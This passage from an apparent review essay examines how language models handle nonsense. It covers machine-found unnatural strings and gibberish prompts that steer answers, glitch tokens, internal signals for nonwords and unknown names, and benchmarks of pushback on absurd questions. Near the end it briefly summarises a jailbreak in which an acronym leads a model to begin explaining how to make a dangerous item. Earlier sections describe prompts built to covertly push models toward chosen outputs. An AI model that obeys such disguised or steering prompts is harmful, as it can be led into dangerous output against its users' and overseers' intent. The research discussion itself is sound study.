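Nobody has yet compared people and models under similar conditions. The adults in De Luca and Lupyan's first experiment read the story once, did not know which words they would have to explain, and answered from memory. GPT-5.1 was instructed to recover the English, had the whole passage available while answering, and could try out ideas first. People given the same instructions, the full text, and plenty of time to make notes might recover much more than the 2019 results suggest.

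## Inputs that belong to no human language

Jabberwockified texts keep their English grammar, and most of what models recovered from them came from that grammar and the function words. Unnatural strings keep hardly any grammar, and most people would take one for a corrupted file, but a language model can often turn it back into a particular English sentence. If the string means that sentence to the model, then some of what people call nonsense has meaning to a model.

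### Noise that models can translate

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used a computer search to find such strings. They count a string *S*′ as equivalent to a sentence *S* if a model *M*, given the string and an instruction *t* such as "translate this into natural language", produces the sentence:

*S* ≡ *M*(*S*′ | *t*)

The search is meant to achieve this but doesn't always. Duan and colleagues found that the translation matched the original exactly for 56% of sentences about invented people and companies and 66% of short arithmetic problems. On an automatic test of whether the meanings matched, the figures were 86% and 65%. Every exact match should pass that test, so a pass rate slightly below the exact-match rate for arithmetic suggests that the test makes mistakes.

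One of the original sentences is "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week." Its unnatural version is a jumble of brackets, backslashes, computer code and occasional German words. "Stock", "price", "last", "Inc." and "20%" remain, some of them stuck to other letters, and "Gold-Mine" appears near the end, but "increased" is missing.

To test whether models could use the strings, the researchers asked plain English questions about them. Some were about the invented entities, so no model could answer them from memory. Others were 100 of the easier problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The table shows the average accuracy of five models that the search had not used, including Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o.

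| Version of the text | Invented entities | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Unnatural string | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled words with inserted symbols | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The unnatural strings closed about 59% of the performance gap between shuffled text and plain English for the invented entities, and about 44% for arithmetic. They also worked in models that the search had not used, whereas a string that exploited an accident in one network would probably not work in another. Chat training doesn't explain the results either, because two base models that saw eight worked examples in plain English solved 38% and 42% of the unnatural arithmetic problems, about half as many as they solved in plain English.

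But the questions about invented entities were easy. They usually asked what a company or person was called or had done, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the right keywords, so a model can name GoldMine by copying the word.

### Filtering noise, or finding keywords

Duan and colleagues think that models filter out the noise and then work out how the remaining words fit together. To measure how much a token matters, they removed it and recorded how far the model's final internal state moved:

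*I*(*x*ᵢ) = ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x* without *x*ᵢ)‖

Here *h* is the list of numbers in the last layer at the last position, and the bars stand for the distance between two lists. Tokens that also occur in the original sentence usually moved the state more than the others, which is good evidence of filtering.

The evidence that models put the words back in order is weaker. The researchers compared a model's internal states for the unnatural and plain versions of a text, each followed by the same question, and found that the states became more alike as the model read the question. But this would probably happen with any two inputs that have the same ending. The researchers also converted some intermediate states into words. For the jumbled input "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", this gave the same words in the same order, with extra copies of "a", followed by "receives a salary". Only the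 added ending was in natural English order.

A rival explanation is that the model relies almost entirely on the surviving keywords. Duan and colleagues concede that their strings inevitably contain tokens from the original sentences, and that strings did much worse when the search had to avoid those tokens. In one of the arithmetic problems, Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The unnatural version keeps Carly, both animals and all three numbers, in a scrambled order. If the question asks for the total number of arms, the right answer is 7 × 5 + 14, or 49, but pairing the numbers differently gives 7 × 14 + 5 = 103 or 5 × 14 + 7 = 77. A model that knows starfish usually have five arms can choose the right pairing without any grammar, much as a model could guess that a player with 88 of one thing for 884 of another was playing American football.

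Keywords alone don't easily explain why models did better on the unnatural strings than on shuffled text, which contained all the original words. Perhaps the search found more helpful arrangements of the keywords, or less distracting noise. The researchers also tried keeping only the most influential tokens of the original. With 70% of the tokens, four models solved 12% to 25% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 41% to 75% for the unnatural strings. But in their example, the starfish problem had lost the number 14, which is needed to solve it. A fairer test would keep every keyword in its place in the unnatural string and replace the noise with different noise. If accuracy stayed the same, the original noise would have contributed nothing.

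Duan and colleagues also trained models on the strings. They took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, rewrote the instructions in unnatural form and left the answers in plain English. Three models tuned on these pairs averaged 0.633 on MixEval, a collection of question sets, almost the same as the 0.641 for models tuned on plain instructions. But models tuned on random tokens in place of instructions averaged 0.551, and models tuned with no instructions averaged 0.576, which is 90% of the plain score. Most of that performance therefore did not depend on what the instructions said. The unnatural strings did raise the score, though keywords could account for that as well.

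Models tuned on unnatural arithmetic problems solved 31.8% of new unnatural problems, while models tuned on the plain versions solved 20.6%. So the unnatural strings have some regularities that a model can learn, though learning to ignore stray code might explain this gain.

### Whether models process them as language

A separate way of processing such strings might suggest that models have a private language. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found signs of separate processing in two small models. They compared prompts written by people with machine-made prompts of five tokens, on tasks such as naming the continent where a place lies. "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" worked better than "belongs to the continent of". In the larger model, machine-made prompts of this kind gave the right answer 46.1% of the time across the tasks, compared with 28.8%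 for human ones.

The two kinds of prompt also activated different parts of the network. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in activated units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. Units typical of human prompts responded to words such as "why" and "noticed", while units typical of machine-made prompts often responded to code and unusual symbols. Kervadec and colleagues tentatively suggested that only natural language used "a genuinely linguistic circuit". However, the difference was smaller in the larger model, where they had identified only six units typical of human prompts and four typical of machine-made prompts composed of real tokens.

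Most of the same group later reached a less dramatic conclusion in *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024). They studied machine-made ten-token prompts that led a model to continue in the same way as a passage from Wikipedia. In 73.2% of the prompts, they could remove at least one token without changing the continuation. The last token was usually essential, because the continuation had to follow naturally from it. Some of the other tokens were keywords, which the researchers could replace only with a few related words, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". In one jumbled prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada.

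When Rakotonirina and colleagues did the same to the Wikipedia passages, they could remove 61% of the tokens on average without changing the continuation. The model therefore relied heavily on a few tokens in ordinary English too. Word order still mattered, since shuffling ruined the continuation for both kinds of prompt. These results suggest that models handle machine-made prompts with a rough version of the processing they use for English, which makes a private language less likely.

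The term "evil twin" comes from *Prompts have evil twins*, in which Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) found unintelligible prompts that work like given natural ones and transfer between models. Rakotonirina and colleagues quote one example, "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect", which was more likely than a plain question about the creation of new stars to get several models to explain how stars form. The prompt still contains the word "stars", and "Produ" and "cation" look like parts of "production".

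### Steering with an irrelevant prompt

A prompt whose meaning is irrelevant to the task can also change what a model does. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts in readable English that were unrelated to the questions that followed. For a set of mathematics problems, the search selected a prompt that told Qwen3.5-27B to act as a scribe copying a forbidden text by candlelight, and to describe the scratch of the quill and the smell of the ink. With this prompt, the model got 46% of the problems right, compared with 34% for the best of seven standard prompts, which recommend general strategies such as reasoning step by step.

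The researchers then replaced most of the English with gibberish made of digits, punctuation and unpronounceable clusters of letters. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish and 54.4% with readable but irrelevant prompts, while the best standard prompt gave 41.1%. Three smaller models showed no clear benefit over their best standard prompts on this test. The gibberish prompts still included a little English, such as "Pick the mark" and "No extra text", and instructions for giving the final answer, and these words may have contributed a good deal to the results.

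Gibberish was much less effective at making Qwen3.5-27B choose option A every time. A direct command produced option A in 92.2% of cases, a readable prompt in 99.7% and gibberish in 56.7%. But the readable prompt had a relevant meaning. The researchers had asked for prompts that would lead the model to the first option without naming it, and this one did so with a metaphor about a cave in which only the first breath leaves a visible cloud. The story of the scribe, by contrast, has no obvious connection with mathematics.

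The prompts that raised accuracy were also hard to reuse. OLMo-3-7B scored 14% on GSM8K with a prompt that Batorski and colleagues had found for it on medical questions, and 90% with a prompt found for GSM8K. By contrast, several models can use the GoldMine string to answer questions about the same invented company.

### Causing, informing and meaning

A string causes an output if a different string would have led to a different output. Gibberish that raises a test score is a cause in this sense, as is any other prompt that affects the reply.

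A string can also carry information, as a tree's rings do about its age. Suppose researchers pick one of 100 sentences at random and turn it into an unnatural string. An observer who has the list of sentences starts with about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100) of uncertainty about which one they picked. If only one sentence mentions GoldMine, and it says that the company's stock price rose, seeing "Gold-Mine" in the string removes all of that uncertainty. If that sentence is number 37 on the list, seeing "37" would also remove it, but "37" doesn't mean that a stock price rose.

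A string means something only if there are right and wrong ways to read it. Someone who takes "The stock price increased" to report a fall has misread it, because English speakers use "increased" for rises. It is harder to say what would count as misreading the GoldMine string.

The definition of equivalence doesn't help, because if a string is equivalent to whatever sentence a model produces from it, the model can't produce the wrong sentence. If the model had produced a sentence about GoldMine's stock falling by 20%, the string would have been equivalent to that sentence instead.

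Researchers can set a standard by treating the original sentence as the correct translation, as Duan and colleagues did when they scored their check. A translation that describes a fall is then wrong. But nothing in the string clearly corresponds to "increased". If another team had started from a sentence about a fall and its search had ended at the same string, that translation would be correct for them. The standard therefore comes from the string's history and the researchers' decision to use that history.

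Agreement among models would not be enough to provide a standard of correctness independent of the researchers. If nearly every model took the string to report a rise, a model that took it to report a fall would be unusual but not yet wrong, since the others might only share a habit from similar training text, such as a tendency to expect good news about stock prices. Speakers of a human language agree with one another too, but they also correct each other's mistakes and accept correction, and no such practice exists for unnatural strings.

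A model's errors are clearest when they involve the English that survives in the GoldMine string. A model that says the price rose by 30% has misread "20%", which has a meaning despite the noise around it. The string is meaningful to that extent, and a model that gets it right is using whatever concepts of prices and percentages it already had. The noise around the keywords may affect the result, but no response would count as misreading the noise.

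The same goes for the gibberish that raised Qwen3.5-27B's score. If it lowers another model's score, the prompt has failed to work on that model, but the model hasn't misunderstood anything.

### Tokens that models rarely met in training

Some inputs give a model even less to work with than gibberish does. Developers fix a tokenizer's list of tokens before they train the model, and a string on that list may hardly ever occur in the training text. Training then does little to improve the string's embedding, so the model has a token for the string but has learned almost nothing about how people use it. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to such "glitch tokens" in 2023, and in 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo described ways to find them automatically.

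One example is "inventoryQuantity", which looks like a name from a computer program. A person who had never seen it could guess that it means the number of items in stock. Watkins reports in *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* that GPT-3 defined it as "a small, usually round, ornament, especially one on a garment". The model had received a single token instead of letters, so it could not pick out the word "quantity" as a person would. In GPT-J, a smaller model that Watkins could examine, most token embeddings are between 0.9 and 1.1 from the average of all of them, but the embedding of "inventoryQuantity" is unusually close, at 0.326.

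This is only one definition from an old model. But it resembles the definitions that Watkins obtained when there was no word to define.

### Definitions of nothing

An embedding is a list of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Tokens occupy only tens of thousands of these points. Watkins picked random points where no token lies, put each one into the prompt "A typical definition of '…' would be '" in place of a word, and let the model continue the text. He tried this on sixteen base models, all small by current standards.

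The definitions were fluent and oddly specific. Group membership was by far the most common theme. Eight of the models defined at least one point, in exactly the same words, as a person outside the Mormon church. Small round objects, pieces of wood or metal, and holes were also common.

Several readers of an earlier post by Watkins suspected that normalisation was to blame. Networks of this kind rescale their lists of numbers before each main step of processing. In a common version, the network subtracts the mean μ of a list from every entry and divides by the standard deviation σ, which measures how spread out the entries are:

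*x̂*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − μ) / σ

Rescaling turns both (1, 2, 3) and (1,000, 2,000, 3,000) into roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the next step receives the same numbers for both. But in many models, each layer adds its result to the list as it was before rescaling, so an addition of ordinary size changes the first list noticeably and the second hardly at all. Watkins had sampled points at distances of up to 10,000 from the average, while nearly all of GPT-J's tokens lie at about 1. At such distances, later layers could hardly change the list. The definitions might therefore be a by-product of numbers that never occurred in the network's training, and not evidence of how it organises meanings.

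Watkins replies that similar definitions appear without any artificial points. A prompt asking for a definition of the empty string, with nothing between the quotation marks, contains only ordinary tokens. At temperature zero, where the program always picks the highest-scoring token, GPT-4's base model defined the empty string as "a person who is not a member of the clergy". GPT-J had often given the same definition for random points.

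This shows that normalisation is not needed to produce such definitions. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* also concludes that normalisation is not centrally important. That does not follow, because extreme points and empty quotation marks could lead to the same result in different ways. In both cases, the model would have nothing useful where the word should be and would have to rely on the rest of the prompt.

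The wording of the prompt does make a large difference. After "According to the dictionary", GPT-4's base model again gave the definition about the clergy. After "According to my dictionary", it defined the same empty string as "to make a hole in something". Changing what fills the gap can matter much less. GPT-J defined the average of all its token embeddings as a person who is a member of a group, and the empty string as a person who is a member of a group of people with something in common. If the gap contributes nothing, then

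P(definition | gap, prompt) = P(definition | prompt)

and the definition gives no information about what was in the gap. Definitions of points at about the same distance from the average as real tokens were more varied, as one would expect if those points contributed something.

One commenter on the post attributed the odd details to how the program picks words. "A person who is not a member of the" is a safe way to begin a definition, because each word is likely to follow the one before. The next words should name a group, and "Church" or "Communist Party" is a likely continuation. What usually follows "a member of the" matters more here than how often a topic appears in the training text. This could explain why communist parties came up more often than the Democrats or Republicans, although American politics must take up far more of that text.

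Always picking the most likely next word, known as temperature zero, can also make a definition look more settled than it is. "A person who is not a member of the clergy" has ten words. If each had a probability of 50%, the whole definition would have a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, yet the model could produce it every time. With a little randomness, GPT-4's base model also defined the empty string as a small, usually round piece of metal.

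Watkins finds the similarity between models unexpected and suspects the recurring themes reveal something about how the models organise the world. But GPT-J and the seven Pythia models he tested were trained on the same collection of text, and dictionary definitions follow similar patterns everywhere. Another commenter tried the empty string on cosmo-1b, a model trained mostly on synthetic text, and got "the set of all functions from X to Y". This is only one result, but it suggests that the default definition depends on the training text.

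A default definition is therefore poor evidence of a concept. To have a concept of something, a thinker must be able to classify that particular thing, draw inferences about it or form further thoughts about it, and here there is no particular thing. Watkins compares the model to "someone guessing the definition of a word they can't see or hear". The model may well have a concept of the clergy, but only the format of a dictionary entry connects that concept with the empty string.

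The definitions don't show that the model lacks a concept of emptiness, either. Watkins expected the empty string to produce definitions of silence or absence, but had yet to see GPT-4's base model give one. But a base model continues text, and a dictionary entry normally continues with a definition, so the model is unlikely to point out that there is no word between the quotation marks, even though that would be a sensible reply to a question.

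## Whether a model can tell that its input is nonsense

A model that replies fluently to nonsense may have failed to detect the problem, or may have detected it and answered anyway. As with the definitions of the empty string, the reply doesn't show which happened, so it makes sense to look inside the network first.

To have a concept of nonsense, a thinker must distinguish nonsense from things that resemble it. "Paris is in Italy" is false but has a meaning. Chilling a drink with fire is impossible, but people understand the description. "Upknocking" looks made up, but it was the nineteenth-century job of waking people in the morning. A thinker who grouped all of these with "gostak" would have a broader concept, perhaps of the odd or the unknown. The thinker should also be able to say what is wrong. "That word has no meaning" and "a number can't smash a pumpkin" are different complaints,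 and if Magidor is right about category mistakes, only the first is about a lack of meaning.

A model may have the concept of nonsense even if it doesn't object to nonsense unprompted, just as a polite person may recognise nonsense and say nothing. But a model that objected only when a prompt raised the possibility of nonsense would use the concept much less than most people do.

### Words and nonwords inside the network

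A model that receives a word in several tokens has to combine them. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) asked whether the result differs when the tokens don't form a word. They took 10,000 English words that Llama2-7B's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words. Each token kept its usual position, so "ing" from "directing" still came at the end.

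Researchers recorded the list of numbers that each layer of the network produced at the last token of every word and nonword. A simple program classified each new item as a word or nonword by finding the four most similar lists among items whose labels it already had. It did little better than guessing in the first layers, but its accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% in layer 13. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

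Kaplan and colleagues checked whether the network was only responding to how often certain tokens occur together. They repeated the test on the second-to-last token of longer words, where the earlier tokens are just as familiar a combination but the word is incomplete. Accuracy was only 61%. If the errors fell equally on words and nonwords, the last token carried about 0.50 bits of information about whether the item was a word, and the second-to-last carried about 0.04. Most of the information therefore appears only when the word is complete.

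*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traces how the same model assembles English words. In layer 1, one component carries a signal from the earlier tokens to the last one, and another combines that signal with the last token's embedding. Busigin and Pinter also built a classifier that uses early layers to predict whether the assembly succeeded. Given a random success and a random failure, it scores the success higher 94% to 97% of the time, depending on how much context the model has.

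But a model can also fail to assemble a real word, so the failure doesn't show that it has detected nonsense. Kaplan and colleagues' classifier labelled "Unitarianism" a nonword and "nonwith" a word. They note that the real words it missed were often rare and complex, while the nonwords it accepted usually looked like real words. In another experiment, they put the list of numbers for a word's last token into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. For 22.6% of real multi-token words, the model failed no matter which layer the numbers came from. It may have no stored entry for these words.

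The 89% also comes from a test in which half the items were nonwords. Suppose instead that a text of 1,000 words contains only ten nonwords, and that the classifier correctly identifies 89% of the real words and 89% of the nonwords. It will flag about nine nonwords and 109 real words. If a model objected to every word with this internal signature, about twelve of every thirteen objections would be to real words.

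Kaplan and colleagues suggest that models "hold a concept of recognized words". "Recognized" is accurate, but "concept" is too strong, because the classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the difference between words and nonsense.

### Known and unknown names

Researchers have better evidence about how models use a related signal, because they have changed that signal and observed the models' replies. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the names of basketball players, films, songs and cities. It counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and left out the cases in between.

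They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the numbers in a layer down into a sum of simpler patterns, only a few of which are active at once. They then gave each pattern a score:

*s* = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

A hypothetical pattern that was active for 90% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.8. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the best patterns were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of name. One became active for the misspelled name "Michael Joordan", for a made-up player, Wilson Brown, and for a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

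To test what the pattern does, the researchers added it to the model's internal numbers:

*x*_new = *x* + *α* × *d*

Here *x* is the list of numbers at a token, *d* is the pattern's direction, and *α* sets the strength of the push. They asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. It normally declined some of them, and with the push it declined nearly all. The push also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the network so that no part of it could write in the pattern's direction, it declined far less often.

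The push was about twice as large as the whole list of numbers the researchers added it to, so its effect is better evidence of what the pattern can do than of what it normally does. Removing the pattern gives stronger evidence because it adds nothing unnatural to the network. The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models.

Ferrando and colleagues found the pattern in the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. Pretraining had apparently produced a signal for unfamiliar names, which chat training then connected to declining. A very simple mechanism may be enough for a rough version of the signal. A forum post, *enumerating objects a model knows using entity detection*, describes neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a model with only 124 million parameters, that appear to distinguish known from unknown two-word names.

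Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responded with an apology that it had no record of him. Their analysis suggests that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever the input is formatted as a chat. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress that group. Unlike "Michael Jordan", "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate these suppressing features, so the "can't answer" features stay active.

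When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". However, activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

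### Nonsense or merely unfamiliar

None of these signals is a good candidate for a representation of nonsense. The table compares four inputs from the experiments.

| Input | Is it nonsense? | Is it unfamiliar to a model? |
|---|---|---|
| "Unitarianism" | No, it is a real word. | Apparently yes, since the classifier took it for gibberish. |
| "nonwith" | Yes, it has no meaning in English. | Apparently not, since the classifier took it for a word. |
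| "Michael Batkin" | No, it is an ordinary name, whoever has it. | Yes. |
| "baking a cake inside a sigh" | Most people would say so. | The event is strange, but every word is common. |

The signals depend on whether the model has encountered something before. Familiar input is often meaningful, but not always, so the signals are least useful for nonsense made of familiar parts.

Familiar parts might even make nonsense harder for a model to detect. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. The features for known names and known answers were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised him, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited the known-name and known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had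 treated recognising Karpathy as evidence that it could name his papers. If this also happens with nonsense, a meaningless question about well-known places and people could get a confident answer because the model recognises all of them.

The "can't answer" features come closer to a concept of nonsense in one respect, because they become active when the assistant questions the premise of a question. But they also become active when it says it has too little information, which is a different problem. More information would help someone who doesn't know which sport Batkin plays, but not someone who wants to know how many doshes the gostak distimmed. A feature that covers both problems without distinguishing them represents something like "this question has no straight answer".

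### How a chatbot handles strange words

In *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques*, Vitevitch (2025) asked GPT-4o in June 2024 to define 52 extinct English words, two for each letter. It defined 36 correctly. Nothing in the prompt had suggested that a word might be unknown, but for eleven of them it sensibly replied that the word didn't seem to be in standard dictionaries and might be a misspelling, a very obscure term or dialect.

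The other five definitions were wrong. For example, "flothery" means slovenly but trying to look showy, but GPT-4o defined it as light, airy or fluffy, perhaps because the word resembles "froth". "Tantrels" are idle, unemployed people, but GPT-4o defined them as mischievous youngsters.

These extinct words have meanings, although most modern speakers would take them for nonwords and Vitevitch treats them that way. The test can therefore show only how often a model fails to recognize a real word, not how often it accepts a made-up one. A model that confidently defined everything, including "zawk", might have done just as well on the 36. A fuller test would mix extinct words with invented words of similar shape and compare the replies.

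Vitevitch also asked GPT-4o to rate 60 invented syllables from 1 for a bad English word to 7 for a good one. People had rated the same syllables in an earlier study. GPT-4o's ratings rose with how common the sounds were in English, but the correlation was weaker than for people's ratings (0.35 compared with about 0.55). GPT-4o's ratings ranged from 2 to 7, although all 60 syllables are equally meaningless. GPT-4o can therefore judge to some extent how much a string resembles English, but this resemblance doesn't indicate whether the string means anything.

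### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable

Every word in "baking a cake inside a sigh" is familiar, so anything that detects that the phrase is strange must respond to how the words combine. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 beginnings like "baking a cake inside" and gave each four endings. In one experiment, 149 people labelled the events as probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense. In another, 50 people rated how likely the events were, from 0 to 100.

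| Kind of event | Example | People whose label matched | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | baking a cake inside an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | baking a cake inside an airfryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | baking a cake inside a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | baking a cake inside a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

People rated the impossible and inconceivable events as almost equally unlikely, and the small difference was not statistically reliable. Yet they usually gave them different labels, so they can't have been calling an event nonsense whenever its likelihood fell below some cut-off.

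To test language models, Hu and colleagues measured surprisal, which is higher for less probable text. For an ending *c* after a beginning *p*,

*S*(*c* | *p*) = −log P(*c* | *p*)

With base-2 logarithms, an ending with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The surprisal was averaged over the tokens of each ending so that long endings would not look less probable just because of their length.

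In all five neural models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-70B, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. Ungrammatical endings, such as "baking a cake inside grasp", were even more surprising. Word frequency can't explain this order, because the inconceivable endings were more common phrases than the others and should have been less surprising. A model that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text failed to separate the four main kinds of event.

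In training checkpoints of another model, OLMo-7B, the distinction between impossible and inconceivable events appeared earlier than the one between improbable and impossible events. So the difference between nonsense and mere impossibility, at least for events like these, is not especially hard for a network to learn from text.

But models do worse on other sentences. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, varied whether an event was possible, how typical it was and how closely its words were related to the context. Under certain conditions, every model they tested did worse than guessing at telling possible events from impossible ones. The models assigned a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer". The first sentence describes something impossible, but "brake" is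 more closely related to "car" than "explorer" is.

This suggests another explanation for some of the results in *Shades of Zero*. A sigh has very little to do with baking, so the weak association alone could make that ending surprising. The failure of the word-counting model is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, but a neural network can learn that two words are related even if they never occur side by side. Inconceivable endings that are closely related to the beginning, such as "baking a cake inside a recipe's flavour", would help test this explanation.

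An older experiment found similar mistakes. In *Testing the Limits of Natural Language Models for Predicting Human Language Judgements*, Golan and colleagues (2023) looked for pairs of sentences that models ranked differently, and asked people which sentence was more natural. BERT scored "This is the week you have been dying" higher than "That is the narrative we have been sold", but people preferred the second. Every model they tested made some mistakes of this kind. The models are old, but the method is still useful because it looks for cases where the more fluent sentence is not the more sensible one.

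Even if a model's probabilities perfectly separated sense from nonsense, that would not be enough for a concept of nonsense, as Pereira's simple model showed. A low probability also doesn't show why a sentence is improbable. What it describes might rarely happen or be physically impossible, or its words might not go together, and a thinker with a concept of nonsense has to know which.

### Nonsense with a point

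Some writers carefully construct remarks that look like nonsense but make a point. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Drivel-ology*, collected over 1,200 of these in six languages. One speaker admires Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit so much that he has bought all the merchandise. Another promises never to forget a favour until he forgets it. Wang and colleagues call this "nonsense with depth" and contrast it with text that has no point, citing Chomsky's sentence as an example.

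Models had to distinguish these remarks from a mixture of proverbs, famous quotations and pure nonsense. The best, DeepSeek-V3, was right 81.67% of the time. This is limited evidence that models can recognise nonsense, because a model can score well by recognising proverbs. Wang and colleagues also report that models often confused pointed remarks with shallow nonsense, a mistake that bears directly on whether they can tell that their input is nonsense.

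Another task tested whether models could find the point of a remark by choosing the right explanation from five. A harder version added a sixth option, that none of the explanations was right. Accuracy fell steeply for every model, and the best score was 26.78%, compared with about 17% for guessing. The drop suggests that models had often found the right explanation by elimination.

The models in these tests were mostly small, and none was a leading model by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are probably out of date. But the requirement behind the tests still applies, because someone who can't tell the joke about Che Guevara from gibberish doesn't fully understand what makes gibberish different, even if they are good at spotting invented words.

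### Not noticing, or noticing and complying

In a 2022 article in *The Economist*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described asking GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt. GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter took such answers as a sign that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

The question presupposes that a bridge travelled across Egypt, which is absurd and false but understandable, so strictly speaking the question isn't nonsense. But a good answer would object to it, as it would to nonsense, and a bad answer to either leaves the same doubt about what caused it.

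Perhaps GPT-3 had information that the question was absurd but answered anyway because it treated the text as a quiz, in which every question has an answer. Willison's *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions* describes a prompt that a programmer called rictic proposed in response to complaints that GPT-3 answered absurd questions as if they were sensible. The prompt told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions and to answer the rest. If this worked, GPT-3 could distinguish absurd questions from sensible ones, even though its usual answers did not show this.

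If a model objects to more nonsense questions when given permission to object, that is good evidence that it can recognize nonsense only if it still answers sensible questions. Suppose a model normally objects to 5% of nonsense questions and 1% of sensible ones. If permission raises these figures to 80% and 5%, the model could already tell the two apart and had mostly been going along with the nonsense. If it raises them to 80% and 75%, the prompt has only made the model more likely to object to any question. The sensible questions should be strange too, because otherwise a model could pass the test by objecting to anything unusual.

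The format of a prompt can change how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat markers, so that it behaved like a base model, and it continued with pickleball. In the chat format, the same model apologised that it couldn't find him. A guess is reasonable without the chat markers, because a text that begins that way nearly always goes on to name a sport.

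A base model's failure to object is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't registered a problem. Asking it outright is unreliable too, since it may continue a question-and-answer text with whatever answer such texts usually contain. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, song or city. It leaned towards "yes" even for names it knew nothing about, although its internal states distinguished known names from unknown ones. Strengthening the "known" pattern pushed it slightly further towards "yes", so the internal distinction did affect the answer, but too weakly to correct it.

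The model noticed if noticing requires only a signal that is present and can affect the reply, but not if it requires a judgment that the model can report and reason from. The evidence that models notice unknown names in the weaker sense is fairly good. It is thinner for nonsense questions, because Ferrando et al. and Lindsey et al. intervened on names and facts. The next step is to look for a signal that separates nonsense questions from strange but sensible ones, then remove it and see whether the model stops objecting.

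A model may also detect a problem only after it has started to answer. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to form a word from the initials of other words and explain how to make the dangerous thing it named. The model spelled out the word, began to explain, and stopped at the start of the next sentence. Their analysis suggests that it had not put the letters together internally before writing them down. Something similar could happen with a nonsense question, so researchers should examine whole replies, not only their openings.

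A model that gives a straight answer to a nonsensical question may have found a reading on which the question makes sense, as a helpful person might. Hu and colleagues point out that someone could levitate a feather "using the number five" if that were the name of a particular hair dryer. When they tested models, they also had to put a full stop after each ending, because "washing your hair with applause" makes sense if the next words are "playing on a speaker in the bathroom". A model that reinterprets a question in this way should say which reading it has chosen.

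In Vitevitch's study, after GPT-4o rated how English the syllables sounded, Vitevitch next asked it how likely it would be to buy a product with each name. GPT-4o doesn't buy products, but it gave ratings anyway, which averaged 3.88 out of 7. It may reasonably have taken the question to be about what people would buy, but the ratings alone don't show whether it did.

### Scoring the objections

BullshitBench, a 2026 benchmark by Peter Gostev, measures how often models object to nonsensical questions. According to Arena, which hosts a description of it, the tests covered over 80 models from 16 providers, using different amounts of reasoning where possible. Three other models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial pushback or acceptance of the nonsense, and the score is the average of their grades. Their grades agree roughly 80% of the time.

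The benchmark tests how models respond to nonsense without being asked to look for it, which is what matters to a user. But *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique, argues that the scores reflect a model's style of reply as well as its ability to detect nonsense. A model that writes "this doesn't quite make sense, but here is how I would approach it" has noticed the problem, yet it may score lower than one that firmly refuses to continue. The critique is right that a model can score low either because it missed the nonsense or because it noticed and answered anyway, and the benchmark alone can't distinguish these cases.

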